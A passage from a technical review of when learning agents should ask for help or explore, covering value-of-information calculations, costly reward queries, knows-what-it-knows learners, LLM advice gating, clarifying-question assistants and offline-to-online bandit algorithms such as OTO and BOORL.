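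$$\mathrm{VOI}=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\max_a\,\mathbb E[\text{value of }a\mid y]\;-\;\max_a\,\mathbb E[\text{value of }a]$$

where $a$ can be a single action or a whole plan. The sum is the average value of choosing after the answer, and the last term is the value of choosing without it. The learner should ask if the difference exceeds $c$. The same test works for a doctor ordering a scan or an engineer deciding which chatbot answers to have people compare.

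Take a known option that pays 0.6 a round and a new one that pays either 1 or 0 in every round, with equal chance. One try reveals which. Over $T$ rounds the learner has three plans:

- **Play safe**, as a pessimist would, and earn $0.6T$.
- **Try the new option**, as an optimist would. Half the time it earns $T$. Otherwise it gets nothing in one round and 0.6 in each of the others. The average is $0.8T-0.3$.
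- **Ask a mentor who knows**, then use the better option. This earns $0.8T-c$.

With two or more rounds, trying the unknown action is better than playing safe, so the mentor's answer is worth only 0.3, whether there are ten rounds or a million. That is the average loss from the one bad round the answer would prevent.

If a bad try traps the learner with no reward from then on, trying earns only $0.5T$. The best plan without an answer is then to play safe, so the answer adds $0.8T-0.6T=0.2T$. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner should be willing to give up as much as 200 in reward to get it.

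In general a bad try might cost $L$ rounds of zero reward before the learner can go back. Trying then earns $0.8T-0.3L$, so the learner should ask if $c$ is below both $0.3L$ and $0.2T$. Otherwise it should try the new option if $L$ is less than two thirds of $T$, and play safe if $L$ is more. For 100 rounds the regions look like this:

| Price of asking | $L=1$ | $L=20$ | $L=40$ | $L=60$ | $L=80$ | $L=100$ (trap) |
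|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | try | try | try | try | safe | safe |
| 15 | try | try | try | ask | ask | ask |
| 10 | try | try | ask | ask | ask | ask |
| 5 | try | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask |
| 0.2 | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask |

In the trap case, if the mentor is right only 90% of the time, the new option gives a reward of 1 a round nine times out of ten when she recommends it. Following her advice then earns $0.5\times0.9T+0.5\times0.6T=0.75T$, so the most she is worth falls from $0.2T$ to $0.15T$. A mentor who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the new option averages only 0.6 even when she recommends it.

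The 90% mentor is also worth nothing when a bad try wastes a single round and at least 14 rounds remain. Even if she advises against the new option, it has a 10% chance of being good. Testing it then earns $0.64T-0.54$ on average, which is more than the $0.6T$ from never trying it, so the learner would try it whatever she said.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger

Many learners ask when their uncertainty passes a threshold, which can lead them to ask when the answer is useless. Suppose the new option gives a reward of either 0.5 or 0. The learner is as uncertain as before, but an answer would not help because the known option is better in both cases.

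Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give the general argument in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. An answer can make the learner more or less confident in an action, but if its beliefs are consistent, these changes average to zero over the possible answers. If the learner would take the same action after every answer, asking therefore doesn't change the reward it expects. Asking can increase that reward only if some answer would make the learner switch actions.

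Uncertainty can also be the same in two situations where asking has different values. Let $p$ be the probability that the new option is good, and take the trap case with 100 rounds and a price of 10. The last column measures the learner's uncertainty as entropy, which is highest, at 1 bit, when both outcomes are equally likely:

| $p$ | Play safe | Try | Ask | Best | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
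| 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 54 | safe | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 58 | safe | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 70 | ask | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 80 | 82 | ask | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 90 | 86 | try | 0.47 |

The learner is equally uncertain at $p=0.2$ and $p=0.8$, but asking is the best choice only at $0.8$. Each plan's value is a straight line in $p$. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, proves that in such cases the best choice can change only where two lines cross. Here it changes at $p=0.25$ and $p\approx0.83$. These points move if the cost of asking, the rewards or the number of rounds changes, so a threshold that suits one task can be wrong for the next.

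### Paying to see a reward

A learner may have to pay to find out how well its actions turned out. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a trial of two cheap treatments in which evaluating each patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation is not worth the money, but ordinary bandit algorithms do not take its price into account.

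*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) defines the general problem. At each step the learner chooses an action and decides whether to see the reward. The reward counts towards its total either way, but seeing it subtracts $c$.

An optimistic learner never asks about rewards when asking has a cost. It plans as if its optimistic estimates were true, and a learner that already knew the rewards would have no reason to ask about them. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because it treats the model it has sampled as true.

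The price also changes how fast regret must grow. Suppose two arms differ by $\Delta$, so that telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit each observation of the worse arm loses $\Delta$, for a total of $1/\Delta$. If the learner has to pay for each observation, the total is about $c/\Delta^2$, however close the arms are. A learner that never tells them apart loses up to $T\Delta$. The worst gap is the one at which the two losses are equal:

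$$\frac{1}{\Delta}=T\Delta\;\Rightarrow\;\text{regret}\approx\sqrt{T}\qquad\qquad\frac{c}{\Delta^2}=T\Delta\;\Rightarrow\;\text{regret}\approx c^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

With $c=1$ and a million rounds, this is about 1,000 for the ordinary bandit and 10,000 for the one with a price.

Krueger and colleagues point out that the best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good. A learner that skips a query has the same information in the next round and fewer rounds in which to use it, so the query still isn't worth its cost.

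A rule that looks only one query ahead can make the learner stop asking too soon. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.60 and arm B 0.50, each over 100 observed rewards between 0 and 1. One more reward can raise B's average only to 0.505 or lower A's only to 0.594, so no single observation can change the learner's choice. The rule therefore gives the next query a value of zero, although several hundred observations might show that B is better. Planning exactly over all remaining rounds avoids this mistake, but with yes-or-no rewards it takes on the order of $T^{2K}$ steps for $K$ arms and $T$ rounds, or $10^{18}$ for three arms and 1,000 rounds.

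Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a shortcut. The learner estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best, and multiplies that number by the query cost $c$. It keeps querying while this total is below a constant times the loss it expects from committing to the arm that currently looks best. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50, the rule was never quite the best, but it was the most robust to the change in cost.

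In an MDP, some rewards are never worth asking about. Every game of chess starts from the same position, for example, so the reward for being there cannot affect any decision. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a corridor that ends in a fork, where only the rewards beyond the fork matter. Rules that estimated the value of information for each state did better there than rules that queried every reward a fixed number of times, but did worse on a plain chain of ten states, where they queried too often.

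Schulze and Evans instead let the learner simulate its future, including what it would do with each observation. An existing planner of this kind, BAMCP, almost never queried in a two-armed bandit with 30 rounds. Its simulations did not use what a query revealed, so a query only lowered the simulated reward. Their version, BAMCP++, learns within each simulation. With more than 15 rounds, its reward came close to that of a player who knew the better arm but was charged for three queries.

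On 25 random MDPs, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2, against 55.7 for a learner that asked about each state and action on the first few visits. But on a ten-state task with 50 episodes, the simpler learner scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9. BAMCP++ had a much larger tree of possible futures to explore there, with the same number of simulations.

Sometimes the learner cannot ask to see a reward directly. It may have to press a button first, or wait until a supervisor returns. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the learner sees the value of two coins only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic learner assigns both coins the same high value, so it takes the smaller one because it is closer.

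In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) also allow for rewards that no action can reveal. An optimistic learner would pursue these forever because its bonus for them never shrinks. Their algorithm adds a bonus to rewards it has observed at least once and assigns the lowest possible value to those it has never observed. This pessimism could stop the learner from looking for unobserved rewards, so it takes turns with a second, optimistic learner that seeks them out. If some rewards remain hidden, the algorithm still approaches the policy that is best in the worst case. Kazemipour and colleagues report that it learned faster than the previous algorithm in more than four dozen benchmarks.

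### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a learner that can reply "I don't know" instead of predicting. An adversary picks each input, and when the learner declines to predict, it sees the output, sometimes with noise. A single prediction that is off by more than $\varepsilon$ fails the whole run, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. There must also be a limit on how many times the learner declines.

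Their first example is a traveler choosing among three paths. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three features. The traveler knows the features but not the weights. The middle path has four roads with features (1, 1, 1) and one with (1, 0, 0). The traveler walks it and finds that the four roads cost 3 each and the other costs 1, for a total of 13. Weights of (1, 1, 1) fit these costs exactly, and with those weights the other two paths would each cost 14. A learner that relied on this fit would take the middle path forever.

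A learner that knows what it knows works out which costs follow from the data. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost $3-1=2$, which puts the bottom path at 14. The top path includes roads with features (0, 0, 1), whose cost the data so far do not determine. The learner is optimistic only about roads like these. It provisionally assumes that they are free and walks the top path, which turns out to cost only 12. With three features, it can take a wrong path at most three times.

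How often a learner must decline to predict depends on what it can rule out. Suppose a bar has ten regulars, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. A learner that memorizes results may have to decline once for each of the 1,024 possible groups. One that reasons about who the two people are starts with 90 possibilities and declines only when the remaining ones predict different results. Each time it declines, it eliminates at least one possibility, so it declines at most 89 times. By the Hoeffding bound, a learner needs to decline at most 185 times to estimate a coin's chance of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

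A learner that must never be wrong may have to decline to answer very often. Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when certain switches out of 40 are all on, and the learner does not know which switches matter. If it guesses "no alarm" whenever it is unsure, it makes at most 41 mistakes. If it must never be wrong, it may have to decline to answer on the order of $2^{20}$ times, or about a million.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as a special case in which a wrong prediction has infinite loss and a refusal has finite loss. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) allows some mistakes to reduce the number of refusals, which covers the range between this learner and one that always guesses. An infinite loss suits a trap, but in the map of the three responses it would make the learner ask whenever asking has a finite loss, even to avoid a mistake that loses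 only one round.

### Query triggers in practice

A learner that uses neural networks cannot list its hypotheses, so engineers need a substitute for the value of an answer. Plaut and colleagues' distance to the nearest precedent is one, and three others are common:

| Trigger | The learner asks when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | several networks trained on the same task give different estimates | the networks may still prefer the same action |
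| Conformal prediction set | more than one action remains plausible | ignores how much a wrong choice would cost |
| Estimated gain from advice | the predicted gain exceeds the price | depends on an accurate prediction of the gain |

Suppose three networks estimate the value of treating a patient at 10, 14 and 20, and the value of waiting at 5, 8 and 9. The estimates vary widely, but all three networks rate treatment higher, so asking an expert is unlikely to change the decision.

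Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible actions. Suppose a robot's planner scores each possible action. Engineers collect 99 past tasks with known correct actions and record the planner's score for each correct action. They use the tenth-lowest of these scores as a threshold. In a new task, the robot keeps every action that scores at least this much. The set contains the correct action at least 90% of the time if the new task comes from the same source as the old ones. If one action remains, the robot takes it, and if several remain, it asks.

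The guarantee is an average over all tasks, so it can hold overall and still fail in the tasks where help matters. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) measured such a failure in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, though their conformal intervals were around the value of advice, not a robot's actions. The intervals contained the measured value 97% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time when the predicted value was positive. Calibrating those situations separately raised coverage there to 85%, still below the 90% target.

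### Pricing a language model's advice

Shihab and colleagues study a reinforcement learner that can call a language model for advice. Each call costs money and time, and the advice may be wrong. Before each possible call, their controller does the following:

1. It predicts which replies the language model might give, including one that it cannot read.
2. For each reply, it works out what the learner would actually do, which may be to reject the advice.
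3. It estimates the reward that would follow, averages over the replies, and subtracts the reward expected without a call.
4. It subtracts a margin for error and makes the call only if the remainder is at least the price.

The learner uses a separate test to decide whether to follow the advice. The lowest plausible value of the suggested action (a pessimistic estimate) must be within a set tolerance of the highest plausible value of any action (an optimistic estimate).

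They tried the controller on two BabyAI tasks, in which an agent in a simulated grid has to go to a named object. The advisors were two small versions of the language model Qwen2.5. The table shows the results with the smaller one, which has 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes:

| Rule for asking | GoToObj: return | GoToObj: calls | GoToLocal: return | GoToLocal: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
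| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Estimated gain, no margin | 0.117 | 139 | 0.107 | 156 |
| Estimated gain, with margin | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking did worse than never asking because the advisor's poor suggestions replaced the actions of a learner that was improving on its own. On GoToObj, the full controller beat never asking with 75 calls instead of 3,408. On GoToLocal, it made 59 calls with no measurable benefit.

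The experiments do not show that the controller chose the right moments to ask. Shihab and colleagues compared it with rules that made the same number of calls at random moments or as early as possible. The controller beat the random rule only on GoToObj with the smaller advisor, and never clearly beat the early rule. The gain seems to come mostly from asking about 75 times, rather than thousands, while the learner is still new to the task. After 500 episodes the advantage over never asking was no longer statistically significant.

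The problem may lie in the estimates of each query's value. In a small simulated task where the researchers could calculate that value exactly, the controller asked 0.12 times per episode, compared with 7.8 for always asking, and closed 47% of the gap between never asking and a reference with ideal advice. On the BabyAI tasks, the margin large enough for their theorem to apply was about 2.14. No query there could be worth that much, so a controller that used this margin never asked. The theorem does not cover the margin that produced the useful results.

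The controller makes fewer calls when the penalty per call is higher. On GoToObj, it made 4.16 calls per episode with no penalty, 0.56 with a penalty of 0.01 and none with a penalty of 0.05.

### Asking users what they meant

An assistant that receives an ambiguous request can act on its best guess or ask the user what they meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, uses the value of information to make this choice and needs no extra training. In the question-answering version, a language model proposes five possible meanings of the request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each meaning, revises the weights, and estimates how good its answer would then be. The assistant asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user of reading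 and answering it. Otherwise, it acts.

One test compared REVOIR with a version that scored questions only by how much they reduced uncertainty about the user's meaning. It used ambiguous factual questions from the CondAmbigQA dataset, simulated users, and another language model as judge. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached a correctness of 0.55 with 5.6 questions per request, while the uncertainty-only version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. With GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-only version and a rule that asked until uncertainty fell below a threshold came close to REVOIR's correctness but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

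Scores on this test fall in a narrow range. Assistants that answered immediately scored about 0.50 to 0.56, depending on the model, and assistants that had seen the reference answer scored only about 0.62. The reduction in questions asked is therefore more convincing than the differences in correctness.

The method also adapts when the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant's best guess is right 60% of the time, and a correction takes the user as much effort as answering a question. Asking first always takes that effort, while answering first takes it only 40% of the time. Similarly, when a bad try of the new option loses only one round, trying is better than asking unless the penalty for asking is very small. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections, REVOIR used 3.6 questions and corrections per request and reached a correctness of 0.57. The version that reduced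 uncertainty scored 0.58 but used 6.9, and the threshold rule used 12 and still scored below REVOIR.

They also tested household tasks such as making breakfast for a user with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many as REVOIR did. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, nearly the same as an assistant that always asked, and it asked an eleventh as many questions.

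Letting an ordinary reasoning model reason for longer did not have the same effect. At reasoning settings above "low", GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers did not improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

REVOIR has not yet been tested with real users, though human annotators agreed with the simulated user on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. It also looks only one question ahead. If a user's choice depends on both a budget and a date, and learning only one of them would not change the recommendation, REVOIR may assign no value to asking about either. Krueger and colleagues found the same fault in bandit learners that value one observation at a time.

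## When should a learner with past data start to explore?

Trying an unfamiliar action or asking a question is worth more when more rounds remain to use what the learner finds out. A learner with a dataset should rely on it if it has one round to act, and explore if it has a million. Sentenac and colleagues study the cases in between. Their learner starts with $m$ recorded rewards from $K$ arms, $m_i$ of them from arm $i$, and then acts for $T$ rounds. They call $T$ the horizon.

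### Regret against the best arm and against the behavior policy

They score the learner against the best arm, with the usual regret $R(T)$, and against the behavior policy, which would go on choosing arms in the proportions of the record:

$$R_b(T)=T\mu_0-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I(t)},\qquad \mu_0=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{m_i}{m}\,\mu_i$$

A company that replaces a working system with a learner cares about $R_b$, because customers will notice if the new system is worse than the old one. The two scores differ by $T(\mu^{*}-\mu_0)$, which the learner cannot influence, so they rank learners in the same order on any single bandit. Their worst cases can still be different bandits, because a learner can lose a lot against the best arm and yet beat a poor behavior policy.

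### Evenly spread data

Suppose ten arms have 100 recorded rewards each and the learner acts for 100,000 rounds. An average of 100 rewards is off by about 0.1, so the best arm can easily look worse than an arm whose true average is 0.1 lower. LCB then picks the worse arm and stays with it, losing 0.1 per round, or 10,000 in total. UCB keeps sampling the arms it cannot tell apart, so on the hardest bandits each arm ends up with about 10,100 samples, enough to detect a difference of about 0.01. Its total loss is about 1,000.

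The general rates for the worst-case regret against the best arm, without constants and logarithms, are as follows, where $m_{\min}$ is the count of the least-sampled arm:

| Rounds | UCB | LCB | UCB, ten even arms | LCB, ten even arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sqrt{1/m_{\min}}$ | $\sqrt{1/m_{\min}}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $T=m$ | $\sqrt{Km}$ | $m\sqrt{1/m_{\min}}$ | 100 | 100 |
| $T$ much larger than $m$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $T\sqrt{1/m_{\min}}$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |

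The tie in the first row is Xiao and colleagues' result for fixed data. When the data is evenly spread, LCB has no advantage against the behavior policy either, because its bound there is also 0.1 per round.

No algorithm can do much better than UCB by this standard. Sentenac and colleagues prove that every algorithm has, on some bandit, a regret of at least

$$\frac{T}{31}\sqrt{\max_{J}\frac{|J|}{T-1+\sum_{j\in J}m_j}}$$

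where $J$ can be any group of arms. The recorded and new samples of a group have to be shared among its members, so at least one member gets no more than an average share. The learner cannot reliably tell whether that arm is slightly better than the rest. UCB's upper bound has the same form, but the constants and logarithms are large. For the ten even arms and 100,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 32 and the upper bound about 14,200, if $\delta$, which sets the width of the intervals, is $1/T^2$.

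Past data help much more when the arms are easy to tell apart. If an arm is $\Delta$ worse than the best and has $m_i$ recorded rewards, UCB pulls it at most $2\log(K/\delta)/\Delta^2 - m_i + 1$ times. With a gap of 0.2 and the same $\delta$, UCB therefore pulls an arm with about 1,270 recorded rewards at most once more. Shivaswamy and Joachims showed in 2012 that a logarithmic amount of past data can reduce regret from logarithmic in time to constant.

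### When the record is lopsided

Now suppose that 991 of the 1,000 recorded rewards come from one arm and the other nine arms have one each. LCB's worst-case regret against the behavior policy is at most about

$$T\,\frac{\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}}{m}$$

which is 0.04 a round here, because the behavior policy mostly chose an arm that the data describe well. UCB goes to the nine arms with wide intervals:

| Rounds | LCB, against the behavior policy | UCB, against the behavior policy |
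|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

These are upper bounds without constants and logarithms, but UCB can indeed do worse in short runs. Sentenac and colleagues construct a bandit on which it has a regret of at least 17 against the behavior policy over the 100 rounds. By these formulas, UCB overtakes LCB after about 5,500 rounds, whereas the two were level from the start with data spread evenly across the arms. If all 1,000 rewards came from a single arm, LCB would play that arm forever and have no regret against the behavior policy.

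UCB does worst when the run lasts a single round and one arm has no samples, because it spends that round on the untried arm. If the known arms give a reward of 1 and the untried one gives 0, UCB loses a full point. UCB is the better choice when the run is much longer than the past data or the samples are spread evenly across the arms, and LCB is better for a short run on uneven data. A learner usually does not know which case it is in, because the run length at which UCB overtakes LCB depends on the unknown rewards as well as on the sample counts.

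### Exploring on a budget

Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm, OTO (offline-to-online), decides in every round whether it can afford to explore. They took the idea from a 2016 paper by Wu and colleagues on conservative bandits, in which the learner knows a safe action and explores only as far as its earnings allow. OTO has no known safe action, so it uses LCB's choice from the record instead. It needs two quantities:

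- $\beta=\frac{\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}}{m}\sqrt{2\log(K/\delta)}$ is the most that LCB's choice is likely to lose per round against the behavior policy.
- $\gamma$ is the safe level, which is the lower end of LCB's first choice minus $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is a number that the user sets.

Let $\ell_i$ be the current lower end of arm $i$, $U$ the arm that UCB would pull now, $N_i^{U}$ the number of times the learner has explored arm $i$ on UCB's advice, and $N^{L}$ the number of rounds in which it has played LCB. The budget in round $t$ is

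$$B(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}N_i^{U}(\ell_i-\gamma)+(\ell_U-\gamma)+(N^{L}+T-t)\,\alpha\beta$$

The sum is the least that past exploration could have gained over the safe level, given the current data. The middle term is the worst case for the next exploratory pull. The last term adds $\alpha\beta$ for every round of LCB, including the rounds still to come. The learner plays UCB if the budget is positive and LCB otherwise.

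Suppose LCB's first choice has a lower end of 0.42, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The safe level is then 0.40, and each LCB round earns a credit of 0.02. An untried arm has a lower end of 0, so pulling it might lose 0.40 against the safe level. With ten rounds, exploring once leaves nine LCB rounds, which earn only $9\times0.02=0.18$, so the learner plays LCB throughout. With 22 rounds or more, it explores in the first round. With 1,000 rounds, it can make 47 exploratory pulls even if the new arms' lower ends all stay at 0. If one of the new arms turns out well, its lower end rises above 0.40, every past pull of it counts as a gain, and the budget may never run out.

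OTO therefore explores at the start if it explores at all, which gives it the most time to use what it finds. Sentenac and colleagues also tried a budget that valued LCB rounds at the safe arm's rising lower confidence bound while leaving $\gamma$ fixed. The learner with this budget resumed exploring near the end of the run, when the information was least useful, and did worse.

If the horizon is unknown, OTO starts with a horizon of 2 and doubles it whenever it runs past that horizon. It also reduces $\delta$ over time so that the intervals remain valid.

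### What the theorem guarantees

For a known horizon, with probability at least $1-2T\delta$,

$$R_b(T)\le(1+\alpha)\,\beta T,\qquad R(T)\le\sum_{i}\Delta_i\Big(\frac{4\log(K/\delta)}{\Delta_i^2}-m_i\Big)_{+}+\frac{12K\log(K/\delta)}{\alpha\beta}+K$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm, and the subscript $+$ replaces a negative number by zero. LCB's bound against the behavior policy is $\beta T$, so OTO gives up at most a further $\alpha\beta$ a round. The sum in the other bound is UCB's regret, apart from a constant, so against the best arm OTO pays a surcharge of order $K/(\alpha\beta)$ that hardly grows with time. With an unknown horizon, $1+\alpha$ becomes $1+2\alpha$.

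A large $\alpha$ makes OTO behave like UCB, while with $\alpha=0$ the budget is never positive, so OTO is the same as LCB. In the experiments, values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 worked best.

The guarantee against the behavior policy has two limits. Sentenac and colleagues state it for every round up to $T$, but when the horizon is known, their proof covers only the total at the end, because the budget counts rounds still to come. In the example, the learner could be about 20 behind after its 47 exploratory pulls and never make that up, though the loss would be small relative to 1,000 rounds. The guarantee is also weak unless the record is large. With 1,000 past rewards split evenly among ten arms, and $\delta=1/T^2$ at 100,000 rounds, $\beta$ is 0.71, which is little protection when average rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a million rewards, $\beta$ would be about 0.02.

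### OTO on simulated arms and on advertisements

Sentenac and colleagues simulated 20 arms with 2,000 recorded rewards, 200 from each of the first ten arms and none from the rest. The recorded arms averaged 0.5 and the others 0.25, except that in one version a single unrecorded arm averaged 0.75. With $\alpha=0.2$ and a known horizon, over 200 runs, they found:

| | 200 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
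| Recorded arms are best | LCB wins; OTO explores briefly, then stays with LCB | the same |
| One unrecorded arm is best | LCB beats UCB; OTO again falls back on LCB | UCB wins by far; OTO explores throughout |

LCB loses about 500 in reward in the last case, since it never tries the arm that gives 0.25 more. When OTO did not know the horizon, it explored in bursts, one after each doubling of its assumed horizon. The budget then caused some loss even where UCB was the better rule, because OTO kept returning to LCB while it still assumed a short horizon.

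They also built a test from a public dataset of mobile advertisements. Each arm was a model that predicts which of ten advertisements a user will click, and the reward was a click. One of them, the old model, had chosen the advertisements in the record, so the record was a biased sample. On that sample, the best new model had an error of 0.566 and the old model 0.666. On an unbiased sample, the same new model had an error of 0.640 and the old model 0.394. A company that relied on the biased sample would have replaced its model with a worse one. Choosing this way earned less than the bandit algorithms in every test.

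With 3,000 rounds, LCB beat UCB. With 300,000 rounds, UCB beat LCB when one of the new models was better than the old one. OTO came close to the better of the two in each case, and nearly matched it with $\alpha$ at 0.3 or 1.

### Saving first, then exploring

*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the budget to arms that share features. OTO's extra regret grows with the number of arms, so it becomes too large when there are thousands. In a linear bandit, the bounds depend instead on the number of features $d$. The key step is a proof that the arm LCB chooses from the past data falls short of the behavior policy by at most about $d/\sqrt m$ per round, with no logarithmic factors.

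Their algorithm, LinOtO, does not count future rounds when deciding whether to explore. With the figures from the earlier example, it would play LCB for 21 rounds before its first exploratory pull, whatever the horizon. This protects the learner if the run stops early but delays learning. In simulations with 100 actions, 20 features and only 100 recorded rewards, all from suboptimal actions, LinOtO's regret stayed close to that of the pessimistic rule over 1,000 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds it flattened out much as UCB's did. When the record included the best action, the pessimistic rule performed best. These results are averages over only five runs. Chandak and colleagues assume that the counts in the record were fixed in advance, so their proof does not cover data collected by an adaptive policy.

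### Sampling from beliefs instead of switching

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, had instead proposed using Thompson sampling from the first round and never switching. They argue that the dilemma has no solution in the worst case, since a barely sampled arm may be good or bad. They therefore score a learner by its regret averaged over its beliefs about the world after seeing the data.

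The argument for Thompson sampling uses two bounds that follow from Jin and colleagues' split of a loss. An optimist's loss is bounded by the uncertainty along its own path, and a pessimist's by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. A Thompson sampler follows the best policy for a model drawn from its beliefs, so, given those beliefs, its path has the same distribution as the best policy's path and both bounds hold. The optimist's bound ensures that the learner gains information whenever it loses reward. The pessimist's bound keeps the loss small at the start if the data cover the policies that might be best.

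For linear MDPs this gives an average regret of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^3}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}+T}-\sqrt{\frac{N}{C}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset, $H$ the length of an episode and $C$ a coverage ratio averaged over the learner's beliefs about which policy is best. Take $N/C=1{,}000$. The difference in brackets is 0.016 for one step, 13 for 1,000 steps and 286 for 100,000 steps. Without data it would be 1, 32 and 316. The full statement of the theorem holds the learner's beliefs fixed while it acts, although the algorithm updates them.

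Thompson sampling's weakness is that it ignores the horizon. Suppose one arm is known to average 0.6 and an untried arm's average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a single round, Thompson sampling tries the new arm 40% of the time and loses 0.12 on average against the better arm, compared with 0.08 for LCB and 0.18 for UCB. Over 1,000 rounds, LCB loses 80 on average, while the other two soon find out which arm is better. Thompson sampling is a good compromise here, but with ten untried arms, at least one of the ten draws exceeds 0.6 more than 99% of the time, so it behaves like UCB. The theorem does not rule this out, because $C$ has no limit when the data omit arms that might be best. OTO would play the known arm if it were given a horizon of one round.

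Hu and colleagues tested the idea on ten arms with 1,000 evenly collected rewards and 100,000 rounds, as in the worked example above. UCB lost reward quickly at first, LCB's regret grew in proportion to time, and Thompson sampling avoided both problems. They also tried learners that switched from LCB to UCB on a schedule, either gradually or in one step, and in every case regret jumped when exploration began. These learners delayed exploration until a time chosen without regard to what they had observed, so the result does not count against OTO, which explores early and stops if the results are poor. Neither paper compares Thompson sampling with OTO.

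### An ensemble as a set of beliefs

A neural network does not supply a probability distribution over policies, so Hu and colleagues approximate one. Their method, BOORL, has two phases:

1. Offline, it trains five copies of TD3+BC, the method that adds imitation to an actor-critic learner. Each copy gets its own random selection of about 90% of the data.
2. Online, at every step, each copy proposes an action and its critic rates it. The learner picks one copy at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the rating, and takes its action.

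All five copies then continue training without the imitation term, on batches of half recorded and half new data. The copies start out pessimistic because plain posterior sampling can perform poorly on fixed data, so BOORL differs from the learner that the theorem describes.

The table averages D4RL scores over three simulated robots after a million offline training steps and 200,000 online steps. Cal-QL is an earlier fine-tuning method, and RLPD learns from scratch with access to the recorded data:

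| Data | Cal-QL | RLPD | BOORL before going online | BOORL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.8 | 74.5 | 8.1 | 89.0 |
| Medium | 87.5 | 102.1 | 64.5 | 105.4 |
| Replay | 86.7 | 87.2 | 63.0 | 105.7 |
| Medium-expert | 104.3 | 101.5 | 92.5 | 105.8 |
| Expert | 103.9 | 104.5 | 106.3 | 108.7 |

BOORL gained most where the recorded data were poor. Across 21 tasks, including six mazes, it finished above RLPD on 14, though RLPD was ahead on the three hardest mazes. Sampling among several copies of the learner seems to matter. On random data from a walking robot, a single learner with the same mixture of old and new data scored 15.4, while BOORL scored 93.6. The method did not entirely remove the early drop in performance. On the walking robot's medium data, the score fell by about 21 points before recovering when half of each batch came from the recorded data, and it fell by 40 when only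 15% did.

### Extensions to Markov decision processes

Even a large dataset can mislead the learner if the environment has changed since the data were collected. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) analyzes regret in this setting and separates the effect of the change from that of poor coverage.

A change in the task also affects how much optimism is useful. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy that had learned to seek high predicted reward did best on a task with altered physics and rewards, while the policy that had learned to avoid uncertainty did best when the task stayed the same. The method, HiP3, therefore trains a range of policies offline. Online, an optimistic linear bandit algorithm picks among five of them at every step, based on the current state and the rewards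 so far.

Over twelve D4RL datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on altered ones. The best competitor in the main comparison, which learned from scratch in a model, averaged 71.9 and 59.4. On the altered tasks, HiP3 used the policy it chose most often for only 42% of steps on average, so it rarely settled on one degree of pessimism.

HiP3 lacks OTO's guarantee relative to the behavior policy, and its performance still drops at the start of online training. It chooses the five policies by trying them out on the new task before the 100,000 online steps begin. When the researchers ranked the policies using data instead, the average over four altered tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4.

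## How do deep learning methods pass from offline to online training?

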